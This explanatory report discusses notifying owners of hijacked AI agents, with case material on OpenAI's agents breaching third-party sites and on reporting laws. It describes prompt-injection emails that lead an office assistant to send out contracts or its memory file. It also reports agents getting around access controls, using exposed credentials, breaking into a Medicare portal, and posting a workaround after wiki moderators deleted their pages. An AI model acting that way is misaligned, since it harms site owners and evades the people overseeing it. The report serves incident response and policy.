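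Someone outside the firm who reports a hijacking usually has no private number to call, and can't tell whether an agent reads email sent to the address on the firm's website. One solution is to email only a reference number and a request that a person call back, leaving out details that would help the hijacker hide. The firm can make this easier by publishing a security contact that reaches a person and that none of its agents can access.

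### What a useful notice contains

The owner needs to know what happened, when, how sure the sender is, what the sender has already cut off, what to preserve, and how to check that the notice is real. For the office assistant, the contractor could telephone and then send this text message to the manager's phone:

> At 10:32 today your office assistant emailed a client's contract to an address we don't recognise. At 10:30 it had opened a stranger's email asking for contracts. We think that email caused the transfer, but it could have been a wrong setting. At 10:36 we cut the assistant off from your mail, files and accounts. Please have someone check the inbox by hand, starting with anything urgent. Don't delete the stranger's email or restart the assistant. Don't discuss this by email, because the stranger may still be able to read it. Did anyone at the firm ask for contracts to go to an outside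 archive? To check that this message is from us, ring the number in your paper copy of our support contract. We will not ask for a password.

In the notice, the contractor separates what they saw from what they suspect, so the manager can correct the suspicion without having to doubt the facts. The contractor also asks whether the firm wanted the transfer, the one question that can't be answered from the logs. If the manager says it did, the contractor can restore the assistant much sooner.

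The message leaves out the memory file, the full prompt and the stranger's email. An investigator will want them, but a copy of the email could hijack another agent that reads it, such as one that summarises the manager's messages. The contractor can hand over the evidence later as files marked for people to read.

### Fake notices

Attackers could also send fake notices. A warning that someone has hijacked an agent gives the recipient a reason to act fast, change a password or install a "clean" version of the software. An attacker could also use a notice to get a healthy agent shut down, or address it to the agent itself. For example, a prompt injection could take the form of an email that asks an office assistant to "preserve evidence" by sending its memory file to a security team.

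Accurate details don't prove that the sender of a notice is honest. If the office assistant sent a contract to an outsider, the outsider knows what it sent and when, and could quote both in a convincing warning. The manager can check the claim without following the sender's instructions by asking the contractor to look in the mail log.

OpenAI's alerts show how a vendor can make notification safer. The customer's software can check the digital signature on each alert, and then fetches the details itself from an address it already knows. A forger who sends an invented ID gets nothing useful. The customer must set this up in advance, so it doesn't help a researcher who writes to a firm for the first time.

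Hoaxes also slow genuine notices. When OpenAI wrote to an Australian government agency in September 2026, the message went to an inbox that attracted hoaxes and was checked once a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

### What earlier notification campaigns achieved

Internet providers have long had to tell customers about infected computers. Livingood, Mody and O'Reirdan of the American provider Comcast set out ways to do this in *Recommendations for the Remediation of Bots in ISP Networks* (RFC 6561, 2012). The options include emails, phone calls, letters and a "walled garden", which restricts the customer's connection and displays a warning. A strict walled garden blocks most of the internet, while a leaky one blocks only what the provider considers malicious.

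The walled garden can notify the customer and cut the bot off from its controller at the same time. But RFC 6561 also warns that a customer who is using a games console or making an internet phone call may never see the warning page. The RFC collects advice and doesn't report how many customers cleaned their machines.

For *You've Got Vulnerability*, Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016) emailed thousands of organisations about industrial control systems exposed to the internet, gaps in firewalls, and servers that attackers could use to amplify floods of traffic. To measure the effect of the emails, they varied the recipient and the amount of detail, sent some organisations no notice for comparison, and monitored the systems for several weeks.

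Notices worked best when they were detailed and went directly to a network's registered contact instead of through a national response team. Such notices raised the share of contacts who took action by about 11 percentage points. Most contacts still did nothing, many of those who acted fixed only some of their systems, and sending a second notice didn't help.

Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) compared email with quarantine in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*. They studied 220 customers of an internet provider whose home devices, such as cameras and routers, were infected with the Mirai malware. Some customers were quarantined in a walled garden, some received only an email, and a control group received nothing.

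| Treatment | Result |
|---|---|
| Walled garden with a notice | 92% clean within 14 days |
| Email only | No observable difference from the control group |
| No notice (control group and two other networks) | 58–74% clean |

The walled garden accounted for roughly 18 to 34 of the 92 recoveries per 100 infected customers, and the rest would probably have happened anyway. The study was small and may have missed a modest benefit from email. It still gives a good reason not to rely on email alone, especially when a hijacked agent may be the first to read it.

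The strongest lesson for AI agents is to combine the notice with a restriction. An owner who ignores an email will probably notice when the agent stops working, and the agent can do less harm in the meantime. The case of the leaked AWS key showed that the restriction has to be complete. A vendor could block an agent's model calls and show the operator an explanation, much as a walled garden does. An agent that delivers urgent laboratory results would need an exception or a fallback, for the same reason that a provider shouldn't cut off a customer's only telephone.

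The high rate of recovery without any notice probably doesn't carry over to agents. Mirai normally lived only in a device's working memory, so restarting the device removed it, but a line planted in the office assistant's checklist survives a restart. Many customers in Çetin's study also succeeded despite misunderstanding the problem. Some, for instance, ran antivirus software on a PC when the infected device was something else. Antivirus software is unlikely to find an English sentence in a memory file, so a notice about an agent has to give more specific help.

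The success of notifications will also be harder to measure. Li and colleagues could scan the internet to see whether an organisation had fixed its server, but an outsider can't scan the private memory of somebody else's agent. Even a vendor that sees the agent behaving normally again can't tell whether the owner removed the planted instruction or the agent hasn't yet reached the task that triggers it.

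### OpenAI's notices to affected organisations

The largest known notification campaign involving AI agents is OpenAI's, and it concerns agents that nobody hijacked. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI began searching its records for other cases in which its agents had misused websites during training and testing. Zahn reports in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* that the company had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September 2026.

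OpenAI notifies an organisation when a model has bypassed its security controls without permission or affected the availability of its services. When in doubt, OpenAI prefers to notify. It divides these incidents into five types: getting around access controls, using exposed credentials, injecting queries or commands, reaching the internal workings of running software, and "agent spam", which means posting on other people's sites. A notice doesn't necessarily mean that an agent saw private information or compromised a system.

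Zahn reports that OpenAI is searching about 50 petabytes of logs to find the cases, month by month, on roughly 7,000 processors, at a cost of more than half a million dollars a day. AI models narrow down the results in three passes before people investigate each remaining case. One month into the search, OpenAI had found nothing else on the scale of the Hugging Face incident, but it expected to send more notices.

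A company's first search may miss a break-in. The Indian Express (2026) reported that Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in by one of its models in September, after an earlier review had found only three. A notice should therefore state how much of the record the sender has searched, so that the recipient doesn't assume a system was found safe because the notice doesn't mention it.

#### The email to Services Australia

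In June, an OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by the government agency Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

| Date (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails an address meant for tip-offs from the public |
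| 11 September, 2:12 pm | The agency's staff find the email in a daily check |
| 14 September | They begin checking whether the vulnerability is real |
| 15 September | They confirm it |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator have learned of the incident |

OpenAI had known for about four weeks before sending the email, which then went unread for almost 36 hours. The company attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised both the delay and the use of a public mailbox. OpenAI had a better opportunity on 1 September, nine days before the email, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, as HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI* points out.

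OpenAI's email explained how the model had got the server to carry out its instructions, listed what the model had read, and reported no evidence that it had seen patient records or kept its access. The email also offered a briefing and supporting evidence. But it opened by describing "a security vulnerability", as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government*, rather than the more urgent news that OpenAI's own model had already used it. A reader sorting through tip-offs could easily have taken the email for an ordinary bug report.

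The email's route and delay mattered far more than its cheerful sign-off or the later news that OpenAI's staff had used AI to draft parts of it, though journalists gave both a lot of attention. HotNews.ro reports that people reviewed the final text and sent it. It also reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company should have informed those affected much sooner.

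An early warning could have avoided most of the delay. OpenAI could have phoned the agency in August to report a possible break-in, said it was unconfirmed, and sent the details later. The agency could then have protected the server and saved its own logs while OpenAI checked the facts.

#### The wiki

OpenAI's agents used the German wiki for about two months. In June the wiki's moderators began deleting the agents' pages, and one agent responded by posting a workaround for the others on a backup page, according to Nolan. The public learned of the incident only in September, when Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

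OpenAI said it hadn't disclosed the activity because it wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. It also argued that the industry had no standard for reporting such cases. This is a reasonable explanation for not issuing a public security alert, but not for failing to tell the site's moderators, who needed to know whose agents were writing there and how to have them stopped.

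Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman on 9 September that the campaign was more "sprawling and significant" than OpenAI had disclosed, and objected to reports that the company had restricted independent auditing of the failures. Representative Pat Ryan complained that OpenAI had refused to answer when he and a colleague asked about similar cases after the Hugging Face intrusion. Researchers then found at least ten more sites that the agents had used in the same way. Two were the personal websites of Polish tech workers, who are unlikely to have a security team to receive a notice.

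On 16 September OpenAI published a voluntary scheme, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of past behaviour. Cases that affect other organisations go on a "Slow Track", Tom's Hardware reports, although the company intends to publish a first notice as soon as possible. Delaying publication can be sensible if it gives the victim time to fix a weakness before others learn of it, but it doesn't justify a delay in telling the victim.

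*OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that by late September, OpenAI's private notices also covered cases that had harmed a website without breaching its security. The wiki would qualify under that rule, but OpenAI can change its rules at any time. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, which covers vulnerabilities it finds in other people's software, states that the policy gives nobody any rights.

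### Legal duties to report

No general law in the EU or US requires whoever discovers a hijacked agent to tell its owner. The existing duties depend on the kind of organisation, the harm, and whether the incident involved personal data. The last column of the table covers the case where an outsider hijacked an agent and no personal data was affected.

| Rule | Who must report | Main trigger | First deadline | Would it apply? |
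|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | The organisation responsible for the data | Exposure, loss or alteration of personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours | No |
| EU NIS2 Directive | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, such as energy and health | Serious disruption, financial loss or harm to others | 24 hours | Yes, if serious |
| EU financial-sector rules (DORA) | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | A major technology incident | 4 hours after classing it as major, and within 24 hours of discovery | Yes, if major |
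| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices | An exploited vulnerability, or a severe incident affecting the product's security | 24 hours | Possibly, for the maker of the agent software |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" | Only if the harm is serious |
| US securities rule of 2023 | Companies listed on US stock markets | A cybersecurity incident that matters to investors | Four business days after deciding that it does | Yes, if it matters to investors |
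| US banking regulators' rule | Banks | An incident that seriously disrupts the bank | 36 hours | Yes, if serious |
| US state breach laws | Organisations holding residents' personal data | Exposure of listed kinds of personal data | Varies | Generally no |

If the payment agent from the quarantine example worked for a bank and an outsider drained its account, the bank might have to report the theft even though the outsider saw no customer's details. The office assistant's firm is too small for most of these rules. If its assistant sent a stranger a confidential price list, the firm might have no statutory duty to tell anyone, but a client contract could still require it to report the loss.

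Most incidents involving an office assistant would involve personal data, though. Under the GDPR, this includes a named person's work email address or a signature on a contract. An agent can also cause a breach without leaking anything, for example by deleting the only copy of a client's file. After a breach, the firm would have to assess the risk, report the breach to the regulator unless a risk to people was unlikely, and tell those affected if the risk was high. A contractor that handles personal data for the firm must tell the firm about a breach without undue delay. This rule is the closest to a duty to notify the agent's owner.

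The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty, which began on 11 September 2026, also requires makers to inform affected users. It is unclear whether the duty covers prompt injection. An attacker who uses a flaw in an agent's permission checks has clearly exploited a vulnerability, but a maker could argue that a model following instructions in a persuasive email is a known limitation rather than a flaw in the product.

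The AI Act sets a high threshold for a serious incident: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a violation of laws protecting fundamental rights. Nolan gives deadlines of 15 days, or two for the most severe incidents, but these come from the code of practice that accompanies the Act, not from Article 55. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but wouldn't say when.

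In the US, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required the largest developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026, but mostly limits these to cases involving death, injury or catastrophic risk. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Fortune that existing US transparency laws wouldn't cover incidents like the wiki. A separate 2022 federal law gives critical infrastructure companies 72 hours to report incidents, but leaves the details and starting date to a rule by CISA.

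Victims can also go to the police voluntarily. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement. But two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, The National (2026) could not establish whether OpenAI had told federal authorities. OpenAI has since begun work on ways to report safety and misalignment incidents to the US government, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

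The European Commission may soon test the reach of the AI Act. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month, although the decision could slip to January. The Commission had sent each company two requests for information and received replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. It asked how many incidents there had been, whether they affected European organisations, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. A spokesperson publicly confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies.

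The companies could argue that the Act exempts research done before a product goes on the market. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Commission finds a violation, it can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Such a ruling would concern the duties of model providers, so a firm whose office assistant follows instructions in a stranger's email would still have to consult the other rules in the table.
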